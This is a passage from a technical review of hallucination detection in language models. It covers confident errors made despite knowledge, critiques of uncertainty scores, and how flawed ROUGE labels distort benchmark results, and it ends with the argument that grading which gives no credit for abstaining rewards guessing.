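Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability is more informative than a yes-or-no label. The estimates may also help more because they contain information about errors, since the model that produces them takes uncertainty scores as input. The results for iterative prompting support this explanation, as the labels did not help at all while the estimates nearly tripled the PRR. The gains with labels, 0.05 on AmbigQA and 0.03 on TriviaQA for semantic entropy, are therefore probably a better measure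 of how much knowing about ambiguity helps. Even these may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose their predictors' settings using the same questions on which they reported the results.

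## Wrong answers from models that know the right one

A wrong answer usually suggests that the model lacks knowledge, but sometimes the model answers the same question correctly when the surrounding text is different. In one test, Mistral 7B correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but it answered "Pacific Ocean" when the prompt began with an instruction to be factual and precise.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) showed that models can give wrong answers with high certainty even when they know the right one. Later that year, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman et al., 2025) based a classification of hallucinations on these errors.

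### Knowledge and certainty

The classification divides hallucinations into four kinds, based on whether the model knows the right answer and whether it is certain of the wrong one. The table illustrates each kind with invented answers to "What is the capital of Australia?"

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model can answer "Canberra" | Certainty misalignment: after a change in the prompt, it answers "Sydney" with a probability of 0.95 | Hesitation: after a change in the prompt, it answers "Sydney" with a probability of 0.4 |
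| The model never answers "Canberra" | Uninformed guess: it answers "Sydney" with a probability of 0.95 | Informed hedging: it divides its answers among Sydney, Melbourne and Perth |

When the model has the knowledge, a different prompt may be enough to get the right answer. Semantic entropy can flag the two low-certainty kinds of error, but not the two high-certainty kinds.

The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B showed certainty misalignment when asked which gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off. In the knowledge test, it correctly answered hydrogen chloride. When the question followed a preamble about a school project, it answered "hydrogen gas" with a probability of 0.98.

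If epistemic uncertainty is defined as distance from the truth, it includes such errors, as well as false answers meant to please the user. When the right answer has a probability of 0.95 after one prompt and 0.02 after another, that distance, measured by KL divergence, rises from 0.05 to 3.91 nats, although the model's weights have not changed.

### Testing what each model knows

In *HACK*, Simhi's group built a separate dataset for each model because models differ in what they know. They asked Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B trivia questions and questions from Natural Questions, and collected six answers per question from each model. They generated one answer by always picking the most probable token and the other five by sampling at a temperature of 0.5.

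The researchers counted an answer as known if all six of the model's attempts matched the reference exactly, and as unknown if none did. For each model, about two thirds of the trivia answers and about a third of the answers to Natural Questions counted as known. The researchers left out the 3% to 5% of questions that fell in between.

They then added new text before the questions each model had answered correctly. Some prompts asked for accuracy, some imitated people with different ways of speaking, and some were ordinary requests such as "Please help me with the next questions!" The models gave wrong answers to 4% to 6% of these trivia questions and 7% to 14% of those from Natural Questions. Prompts that asked for accuracy produced errors at similar rates.

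Some of the prompts are more leading than they look. One tells a story, with deliberate spelling mistakes, about two students, Alice and Bob. Bob is the weaker student, needs only half marks to pass, and has to answer the questions, so a wrong answer could fit the story. Four people rated five of the prompts for neutrality on a scale from 1 (very neutral) to 5 (very leading). The average was 2.56, compared with 3.60 for prompts that people use to get around a model's safety training.

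The new prompts also showed the model only one sample question with its answer, while the knowledge test showed three. Removing all three from the knowledge test changed about a fifth of the classifications, so some of the errors may come from having fewer samples rather than from the new text.

### Checking the classification by steering

To check whether the knowledge was there, Simhi and colleagues used steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it writes an answer. Their vector was the difference between the average activations for right answers and for wrong ones. They added a multiple of it to the outputs of the 48 attention heads whose activations best distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

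The vector is the same for every question, so it cannot contain the answer to any particular one. If steering turns "Pacific Ocean" into "Indian Ocean", the right answer most likely came from the model itself.

| Share of wrong answers that steering corrected | Answer known | Answer unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 13% to 21% | 5% to 7% |
| Natural Questions | 7% to 23% | 2% to 7% |

The ranges cover three models and four kinds of prompt. The text of *HACK* gives a maximum of 22%, but its tables include a result of 23.2%. In every case, steering corrected more of the wrong answers when the model knew the right one, but it also changed up to 7% of right answers to wrong ones.

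This is good evidence that the two groups differ. However, steering failed on at least three quarters of the errors where the model supposedly had the knowledge, so a failure does not show that the model lacks it. Each group also had its own steering vector, and one vector may have worked better than the other. Applying the same vector to both groups would be a fairer test.

### How many of these errors are certain

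The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

Of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer, 9% to 43% were made with high certainty. The table gives the figures for two versions of Mistral 7B.

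| Measure of certainty | Base, trivia | Base, Natural Questions | Instruction-trained, trivia | Instruction-trained, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 17.6% | 39.6% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| Gap between top two tokens | 18.1% | 42.1% | 21.8% | 27.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2% | 20.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% |

Base Mistral gave wrong answers to about 9% of the Natural Questions items whose answers it knew. About 40% of those errors were certain by the probability measure, so the model was confidently wrong on roughly 4% of the questions it knew, compared with about 1% for trivia. Such errors are uncommon, but a system that answers millions of questions would still make many of them. The study did not count confident errors on questions the model did not know the answers to, so it does not show how common confident errors are overall.

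An answer can also count as "certain" at a modest probability. For base Mistral, the probability threshold was about 0.5. One printed example of an error classed as certain has a first-token probability of only 0.31, though its semantic entropy is zero. Instruction training raised the probabilities. About 20% of base Mistral's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma 2 27B's errors were about as certain as those of the 9B version, or slightly more so.

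To rule out chance, the researchers checked whether the same high-certainty errors recurred after different prompts. For base Mistral on Natural Questions, 41% of the questions that produced a high-certainty error after at least one of two prompts produced one after both, compared with 14% for random selections of errors. Part of this difference comes from sorting errors by certainty at all. In a related check between two of the prompts, the least certain errors also recurred more often than random ones, though less often than the most certain.

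The reference answers can also cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, as two of the six examples printed in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* show. One question asks who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The model changed its answer from June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, to Molly Parker, from the 2018 remake. Both are right because the question is unclear. Another question asks for the measure of the number of species in an area, and the model changed its answer from "biodiversity" to "species richness", which is the better answer. Six examples are too few to estimate how many labels are wrong. The researchers removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors using rules for detecting synonyms and near matches, but such rules would not catch these two.

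### How well existing methods catch them

A method that reduces hallucinations can do well on average while missing most of the certain errors. Simhi's group therefore defined the CM-Score, where CM stands for certainty misalignment:

CM-Score = certain errors despite knowledge that the method catches / all certain errors despite knowledge

If a method catches 60 of 200 such errors, its score is 0.30. A strict version of the score counts only errors that all three measures rate as certain, and a looser version counts errors that at least one measure rates as certain.

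The paper compared three existing approaches on base and instruction-trained versions of the three models. Prompts telling the model to reflect on its answer or to use examples that do not exist scored lowest. Withholding uncertain answers came next, and worked well on errors in general but much less well on errors made with certainty. Linear probes, which predict errors from the model's hidden states, did best and were only slightly worse on these errors.

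Withholding uncertain answers did poorly partly because the researchers selected errors with low uncertainty for the test. The result for probes is more informative, and it agrees with the earlier finding that hidden states help most with confident errors. A probe trained on errors from one kind of prompt also worked almost as well on errors from another, so the errors seem to have something in common in the model's hidden states.

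The researchers then trained a probe on data with a higher share of high-certainty errors (65%). It beat the existing methods on the CM-Score by 1% to 5%. The gain is small, and the probe only flags unreliable answers and does not correct them.

### Whether a right answer proves knowledge

The classification treats six right answers as proof of knowledge, but a fairly unsure model could pass this test. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.3. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the right answer rises to 0.84, so all five sampled answers would be right about 43% of the time. The sixth answer, generated by always taking the most probable token, would also be right. A small change in the prompt could then lead the model to give the wrong answer.

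One could also argue that a model never really knew where the Java Trench was if it names the wrong ocean after a harmless preamble. On this view, knowing a fact means giving the right answer whatever the surrounding text, so the errors show fragile knowledge rather than a failure to use solid knowledge. The steering results do not settle this, because steering should also bring out the right answer more easily when that answer is already the model's close second choice.

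The test can also label a fact "unknown" when the model has stored it. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that models may store facts that they consistently fail to produce. The small share of "unknown" answers that steering corrected may include some such cases.

Another approach looks for the right answer inside the model. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) took confident errors from eight subject areas, each with a probability of 0.97 or more, and traced them through the layers of a model. For well-known facts, such as the Nobel Prize of 1968, the late layers suppressed the right answer. For obscure facts, such as the founding year of the University of San Diego, the right answer was not among the 50 most probable tokens at any layer. These results fit the distinction between known and unknown answers and don't depend on changing the prompt, but they cover only a handful of cases and don't estimate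 how common each kind of error is.

### The clustering critique

Scores based on agreement between samples miss confident errors whether or not the model has the relevant knowledge. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, by Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), attributes this weakness to the fact that the methods work like clustering. Clustering algorithms sort items into groups without using correct labels, and the usual checks on them measure how tight and well separated the groups are. If every sampled answer is "Sydney", the answers form a tight group and pass such a check, even if that answer is wrong.

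Semantic entropy explicitly clusters answers by meaning. Other methods compute the similarity between every pair of answers and use the results to estimate how many distinct meanings there are. Chen and colleagues regard this as clustering without assigning answers to groups.

Their case is weaker for P(True), in which the model judges its own answer. They show that hidden states with high and low P(True) form separate groups and conclude that the method clusters the model's beliefs. But the model computes P(True) from its hidden states, so some separation is unsurprising.

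They exempt three kinds of method from the critique: token entropy, ensembles of different models, and classifiers trained on labelled answers. However, token entropy would miss a confident error just as semantic entropy does, so the problem comes from using only the model's own output distribution, not from clustering. Ensembles and trained classifiers add outside information, from other models or from labels.

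Chen and colleagues also found that the methods disagree about which questions are uncertain. For Qwen2.5 32B on school science questions, they compared the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain. The lists from semantic entropy and P(True) shared only 8% of their combined questions. At that rate, two lists of 100 questions from a set of 1,000 would have about 15 in common, compared with about 10 for random lists. This makes it hard to believe that both scores measure the same underlying uncertainty.

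Chen and colleagues consider the objection that uncertainty is supposed to describe a model's belief. On this view, if a model has learned a falsehood from its training data and firmly believes it, an accurate measure of belief should show high confidence, and the fault lies in the model. They accept that such a measure is useful for research, but reply that a safeguard has to separate right answers from wrong ones, and that researchers already judge scores this way when they report AUROC. Their reply is convincing for anyone who uses a score to decide which answers to trust.

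A second objection is that agreement between samples works well enough, given the high AUROCs in published tests. The paper replies that easy cases dominate these averages. It proposes setting a threshold that flags fewer than 0.1% of right answers and counting the errors that are still flagged. This test would be demanding, but it would mostly measure how well the score catches errors with extremely high uncertainty. The share of errors among the answers with the lowest uncertainty would measure confident errors more directly.

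### False claims that follow other false claims

In a long answer, one false claim can lead to others, because everything the model has already written becomes part of its input. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested whether semantic entropy can detect these later false claims. Four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote long factual answers, and Claude, with access to web search, checked each claim.

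False claims tended to occur together. In answers by the 8B model that contained both true and false claims, a claim was false 50% of the time when the previous claim was false, and 29% when the previous claim was true.

Chakrabarti scored each claim using 25 other answers from the same model to the same prompt. A smaller model classified each answer as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither, and the score was the entropy of the three shares.

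| Model | First false claim (nats) | Following false claims (nats) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | −28% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | −31% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | −33% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | −34% |

Semantic entropy was lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first ones, and the claims that followed were nearly four times as numerous (10,900 compared with 2,858). Chakrabarti concludes that semantic entropy does not detect them.

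That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The comparison covers only false claims, so it doesn't show whether the score still ranks later false claims above true ones. The score is also zero whenever none of the 25 answers mentions the subject of a claim, because they all count as neither supporting nor contradicting it. Later claims may contain details that other answers leave out, which would lower the score even if the model were guessing. Farquhar's group avoided this problem in biographies by asking the model questions about each claim directly.

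The 25 answers also started from the original prompt rather than from the first false claim, so they do not measure how certain the model was after making the mistake. In a separate measurement of that certainty, a model's token entropy rose sharply when it began its first false claim, then lost half of that rise within one token. Its KL divergence from a larger model also rose, but took about three tokens to fall by half as much. This fits the general argument that a model's own uncertainty can fade while its distance from a better model remains, but both changes are too brief to explain errors several sentences later.

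### What the scores were meant to detect

Defenders of semantic entropy can reply that it was meant to detect only confabulations, as Farquhar's group stated from the start. If semantic entropy misses errors that were chosen for a test because the model was confident in them, the result confirms this limit but does not refute the method. The critique applies to people who present a low score as evidence that an answer is true.

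The errors that Simhi's group studied are stable across samples from the same prompt, so they are not confabulations by the usual definition. They are still arbitrary in another way, because an irrelevant preamble changes the answer. If a system sampled answers after several different prompts, including the plain one, all of these errors would show up as disagreement, since by definition the model answers the plain prompt correctly. The mitigation methods compared in *HACK* do not include this approach. It would also raise the uncertainty score of some right answers, so it would need to be tested separately.

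Varying the prompt would not reveal an uninformed guess that the model repeats whatever the wording. Detecting such a guess requires information from outside the model, such as search results, a labelled answer or an answer from a second model that does not make the same mistake.

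## How benchmark labels distort the results

Nearly every AUROC and PRR in the preceding sections depends on labels that mark each answer as right or wrong. These labels contain errors, and if the errors follow the same pattern as a detector's scores, the detector looks better than it is.

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, measured this effect for ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. It was designed to score summaries, but many studies of hallucination detection have used it to mark answers to questions. When the researchers replaced ROUGE with an LLM judge, most of the detectors they tested did worse, some much worse.

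### How a right answer fails the ROUGE test

The version called ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference. Dividing the length of this series by the number of words in the answer gives the precision, and dividing it by the number of words in the reference gives the recall. The score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

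An answer counts as right if its F1 reaches a threshold, which was 0.3 in these tests. One question was when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer was "1813". The model replied, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." Only one of its 12 words matches, so the precision is 1/12, the recall is 1 and the F1 is 2/13, or 0.15. The answer counts as a hallucination because its F1 is below the threshold.

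An answer of n words that contains a one-word reference has an F1 of 2/(n + 1), so it passes the threshold only if it has five words or fewer, whatever the other words are. Wrong answers can also pass. For a question about the number of episodes in a television season, "23 episodes" has an F1 of 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

The models were prompted to answer as briefly as possible but often did not. On Natural Questions, a set of Google queries, Mistral 7B's accuracy was 7.8% when graded with ROUGE and 39.0% when graded by the judge, GPT-4o-mini.

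### Checking the labels against people

To find out which labels were better, Janiak and colleagues had three people mark 200 of Mistral's answers to these queries. They deliberately included answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. The published figures fit only one set of counts:

| | Wrong according to people (70) | Right according to people (130) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE marked as wrong | 67 | 100 |
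| Judge marked as wrong | 67 | 24 |

Both methods caught 67 of the 70 wrong answers, a recall of 0.957. But only 67 of the 167 answers that ROUGE marked as wrong really were wrong, a precision of 0.401. The judge's precision was 0.736. (One passage of the paper calls ROUGE's precision high, which contradicts its own table and abstract.)

These figures show that ROUGE rarely passed a wrong answer but rejected most of the right ones. Because of how the researchers chose the answers, we can't infer how often either method errs on ordinary answers.

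### What happened to the detectors

The researchers then scored semantic entropy and five other detectors with both sets of labels, on about 11,600 questions from three datasets. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens of an answer are on average, and length-normalized entropy is the raw entropy of sampled answers, adjusted for their length. Eigenscore measures how widely the hidden states of several sampled answers are spread, while LogDet and eRank measure a similar spread within a single answer. The table gives each detector's AUROC when the prompt contained no example answers.

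| Detector | Mistral, Natural Questions: ROUGE | Judge | Mistral, three datasets: ROUGE | Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, three datasets: ROUGE | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.679 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.617 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.686 |
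| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.765 | 0.638 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 | 0.678 | 0.544 | 0.545 | 0.520 |

Perplexity fell the most, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, calculated relative to the lower score, but the drop is 31% of the original score. Guessing gives 0.5, so perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

The detectors' ranking also changed. For Mistral on Natural Questions, semantic entropy ranked fourth with ROUGE labels and first with the judge's labels. Across both models, it was the most stable of the six detectors.

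Another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how many answers count as wrong. For Mistral on trivia, semantic entropy fell from 0.808 with the ROUGE labels to 0.510 with the judge's. A random score would also fall, from about 0.71 to 0.35, so semantic entropy's lead over chance did not shrink.

None of the AUROCs is below 0.5, which suggests that the researchers reported each detector in whichever direction worked better. Mistral's longer answers had lower perplexity, and ROUGE tends to mark long answers as wrong. The AUROC of 0.852 may therefore mean that low perplexity went with a "wrong" label, the opposite of what an uncertainty score should show. If so, the original result was even less meaningful than the re-evaluation suggests.

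Adding five short example answers to the prompt made the models' answers look more like the references, which narrowed many of the gaps but did not remove them. On Natural Questions, the score for perplexity with Mistral still fell from 0.804 to 0.632.

### Why answer length competes with the detectors

With ROUGE labels, the number of tokens in Mistral's answers to Natural Questions had an AUROC of 0.934, higher than any of the six detectors. With the judge's labels, its AUROC was only 0.634. The ROUGE threshold makes long answers fail, so length predicts the label even when it has little to do with whether the answer is factually correct. Any detector whose score rises with length also benefits. For Mistral, the correlation with length was 0.89 for Eigenscore, 0.80 for eRank and 0.63 for semantic entropy.

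Janiak and colleagues showed this distortion by repeating sentences in the models' answers. Repetition adds no information, but four repeats raised one AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964. For example, if the reference answer is "1813", the answer "It was 1813" has an F1 of 0.5. Writing it twice lowers the F1 to 0.29, so the benchmark labels a right answer a hallucination.

Answer length still helps somewhat to detect hallucinations when the labels are better. When the prompt included examples, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, averaged over the three datasets. Only semantic entropy did better, at 0.732. For Llama, the average length reached 0.721 and the variation in length 0.751, compared with 0.773 for semantic entropy. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that models elaborate to make a false answer coherent and that one mistake leads to more.

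A high AUROC does not by itself show that a detector measures missing knowledge, because response length, which is not a measure of knowledge, scores about as well on tests based on correctness as several detectors that are supposed to measure uncertainty. This counts against Kang and colleagues' claim that such tests inherently target epistemic uncertainty because correctness reflects whether the model can produce a valid answer.

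### When label errors do not cancel out

One might expect labelling errors to affect all detectors equally. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that this is true only if the errors are unrelated to the uncertainty scores. Let a be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. Their result then simplifies to

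measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

If a and b are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Both move towards 0.5, but their order stays the same. Random label errors therefore cannot explain why most detectors looked better with the less accurate ROUGE labels, so the errors must have been related to the detectors' scores.

Suppose there are four answers: one short and right, one long and right, one short and wrong, and one long and wrong. A score that measures only length has an AUROC of 0.5, because the right and wrong answers are equally long. If the labels mark the long right answer as wrong, three answers now count as wrong. Two of them are longer than the one remaining right answer and one is equally long, so this single labelling error raises the AUROC to 0.83, even though length still doesn't predict which answers are actually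 wrong.

Santilli and colleagues looked for this effect in eight uncertainty scores and seven ways of labelling answers, using four models and four datasets. Many of the scores correlated with answer length, and labels based on word overlap or embeddings also depended on it. When length itself was used as a detector, it did well with those labels but came last with labels from language models.

Answer length did better than that in Janiak's tests, even with the judge's labels. The prompts may explain some of the difference, because Santilli's group asked for one brief but complete sentence, which probably made the answers more uniform in length.

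The choice of threshold adds more errors. Earlier studies used ROUGE thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, and the best value depended on the dataset and on how wordy the model was. Using recall alone avoids the penalty for length, so the sentence about *Pride and Prejudice* would score 1. But a model could then pass by listing many answers if one of them was right.

Factors other than length could cause the same kind of distortion. Rare words, for example, could both raise a model's uncertainty and reduce the overlap with the reference.

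### What LM-Polygraph standardized

Results from different studies are hard to compare when each uses its own labels, prompts and detectors. *LM-Polygraph* (2023) introduced a shared program that collects many uncertainty scores. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) turned it into a benchmark with nearly 30 scores. The benchmark covers question answering, translation, summarization and checking claims in biographies in four languages.

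The benchmark uses PRR for whole answers, so it needs no threshold for what counts as right. For most questions with free-form answers, it also replaces ROUGE with AlignScore, a small language model trained to check whether one text supports another. AlignScore checks whether the model's answer supports the reference, so extra words should not matter if, for example, the answer is "Published in 1813" and the reference is "1813".

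On summaries, conditional pointwise mutual information was far ahead of the other uncertainty scores when ROUGE supplied the quality labels, but not when AlignScore did. Vashurin and colleagues suspect that ROUGE was at fault.

They also grouped the results by output length. The PRR for the probability of the whole answer fell from 0.71 for outputs of one or two characters to 0.26 for those over 210. Semantic entropy fell from 0.64 to 0.44, while Deg, the average difference between sampled answers, hardly changed (0.64 and 0.63). This comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from that of task type, because the shortest outputs include answers to multiple-choice questions and the longest include summaries and worked mathematics. Still, a single average over all lengths would not show that the simplest score, the probability of the whole answer, did best on the shortest outputs. The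 researchers criticize earlier studies for omitting this score as a baseline.

### What the labels count as a hallucination

Even accurate labels can distort the results if they count refusals as hallucinations. Janiak and colleagues counted them this way, although a reply such as "I don't have enough information" doesn't mislead anyone. With examples in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 Natural Questions items, and these refusals made up about 27% of the answers labeled as hallucinations by the judge. A detector could therefore raise its score just by recognizing refusals. Refusals are also longer than one-word answers, which may partly explain why length worked well as a detector for Llama. They matter less for Mistral, which refused only 117 of the same questions.

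Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers and found that 55, including *The Illusion of Progress*, treated all wrong outputs alike. They also tested whether detectors respond more to openly expressed doubt than to confident errors. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B up to 30 rewordings of each question, with several instructions and sampling settings, and then sorted the questions that the models had got wrong into three groups. The table gives the average hallucination score, from 0 to 1, across seven uncertainty-based detectors. The two columns differ in whether one of the instructions used for sorting invited the model to say "I don't know".

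| Group | No invitation | With invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Some variation produced the right answer | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| None did, and the model never expressed doubt | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| None did, but the model expressed doubt at least once | 0.61 | 0.57 |

The detectors gave the highest scores to questions where the model had expressed doubt. With the invitation, the detectors missed 50% of the errors in the middle group and 31% in the doubt group. Kim and colleagues conclude that detectors mostly respond to expressed uncertainty, which the researchers do not count as hallucination.

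The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, partly because scores varied widely between the seven detectors, with standard deviations of 0.19 to 0.29. More importantly, the labels describe questions rather than individual answers. A question goes into the doubt group if the model expressed doubt in response to any variation of it, but the detectors received only the original question. Adding the invitation raised this group from 2% to 32% of the errors. Many of the answers to the original questions in this group may have been confident and wrong, in which case flagging them was correct.

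Their main recommendation, to report expressed doubt separately from confident errors, does not depend on this result. Following it in Janiak's tests would have shown how much of each AUROC came from refusals.

### The limits of LLM judges

LLM judges are the best automatic labelling method in these comparisons. Santilli and colleagues collected four human ratings for each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5 7B. AlignScore and a larger Qwen model used as a judge agreed with the human ratings better than word-overlap and embedding measures did. But the judge in Janiak's study marked 24 of 130 correct answers as wrong, in a sample that included difficult cases.

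A judge's agreement with human raters is also limited evidence that its labels are correct. Santilli's raters had to compare each answer with the reference and ignore what they knew about the subject. If the reference is wrong or incomplete, as some of the answer lists in Goloburda's tests were, the raters and the judge will make the same mistake.

The reliability of automatic labels varies with the task and the language. When Vashurin and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels for biography claims, they agreed with human labels on 98% of the English claims but 89% of the Arabic, Russian and Chinese ones. Only 16% of the Russian claims in this check were false, so labeling every claim true would have been right 84% of the time.

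A judge can also share a bias with the detector. If one model both judges the answers and helps compute the uncertainty score, Santilli and colleagues expect the two to make related errors, which could inflate the results. When a model states its confidence in words, its vocabulary or style might also influence the judge. Both concerns are plausible, but Santilli and colleagues did not measure either effect. A judge from a different model family should help, although models from different companies also share many errors.

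### What a sound validation should report

- **Labels:** the labelling method with its threshold, or the judge model with its prompt, and how often people agreed with it on a random sample from the same task and language.
- **A second set of labels:** whether the detectors keep the same order under another labelling method.
- **Baselines:** results for answer length and for the probability of the whole answer, as well as results within groups of similar length.
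- **Direction:** whether a high score was supposed to mean an error before the researchers saw the results.
- **Refusals:** the number of refusals and openly unsure answers, and the results without them.
- **Types of error:** separate results for confident errors and for errors that vary between samples, with the number of each.
- **Questions:** how many are unclear or have several right answers, and whether the references include all of those answers.

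## Grading that gives credit for not answering

Benchmark scores influence which models developers build and release. Most benchmarks treat "I don't know" as a failure, so a model that guesses when unsure scores higher than one that abstains. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why hallucinations survive the training meant to remove them. It also explains why hallucinations arise even if the training text contains no errors. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds experiments on newer models.

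### Why clean training text still leads to errors

Developers first fit a model to a large body of text (pretraining) and then adjust its behaviour (post-training). The first half of the argument, which covers pretraining, shows that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling them from false ones.

To compare the two tasks, Kalai and colleagues turn the language model into a classifier. Let V be the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible false ones. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and rejects it otherwise. Half of the test statements come from the same error-free source as the training text, and the other half are false statements drawn at random. Then

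model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − V/E − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the source assign to the accepted statements. It is a weak measure of miscalibration, and pretraining should make it small.

The proof deals with the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately:

- **It accepts a false statement.** The model must generate that statement with a probability above 1/E, but the statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the test. The mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.
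- **It rejects valid statements.** If δ is zero, the model gives the rejected statements the same total probability as the source does. The valid ones among them can take up at most V/E of this, since each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest must fall on false statements.

Suppose the training text never mentions a person's birthday. There are 365 possible statements, one of them valid, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. That probability is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every statement and is wrong on the valid half of the test. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 0.997, which matches the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

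A model can avoid these errors by being miscalibrated. For example, a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. The bound applies to models that closely imitate their training text, which usually gives an answer.

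### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues use "epistemic uncertainty" for cases where the training data lacks the necessary knowledge. Their main example is arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which no pattern can predict.

They estimate how many such facts a model lacks with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once is an estimate of the chance that the next fact from the same source will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The birthdays that appeared once are used only to estimate how many others never appeared. The errors need not be about those birthdays, since the model could have memorized them.

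The full bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of examples whose fact appears once, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. With s = 0.2 and δ = 0, the bound is 0.08 for a million examples and 0.18 for 100 million. A second result shows that some calibrated model has an error rate close to or below s, so the bound is nearly the best possible when N is large.

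Errors of this kind should vary between samples, because a calibrated model with no information spreads its probability over many answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Semantic entropy should detect such errors, though post-training can make them harder to detect by making a model repeat one answer.

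The theory assumes that the source of the training text contains no false statements, so real error rates could be higher. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala judged truth only by this source, so a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 theorem is more general because it allows any division of statements into valid and false.

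### Causes other than missing knowledge

Kalai and colleagues list four other causes of error.

| Cause | Example | How it differs from missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Poor model | Counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" | The question contains the information, but the model handles it badly |
| Computational hardness | Decrypting a coded message | The answer may follow from the message, but finding it takes too much computation |
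| Unfamiliar input | "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" | The model may have the knowledge but fail to apply it to an unusual question |
| Errors in the training text | A common misconception | The model has learned an answer, but it is false |

In ten attempts at the letter-counting question, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. Counting letters is hard for models because they receive text as tokens rather than letters. Reasoning helped with this problem, and more facts would not have.

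A simpler case is a model that predicts each word from only the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model makes the same prediction for both, although the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If the two openings are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time, no matter how much text it is trained on.

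Invented references are harder to explain by missing knowledge. Models often invent them, even though people usually mention a publication in several places, so few references should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store such details less reliably than a database would.

If epistemic uncertainty is defined broadly, as distance from the truth, all of these errors are epistemic. An uncertainty score would not show what caused each one. The counting errors, for example, varied between attempts, as errors from missing knowledge often do.

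### Why guessing pays

If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, even a random guess at someone's birthday has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may give an abstention 3 or 4 points out of 10, but a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6. One of the nine, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports calibration error, which does not measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrong with 0% stated confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

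Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA. The last column shows right answers minus wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

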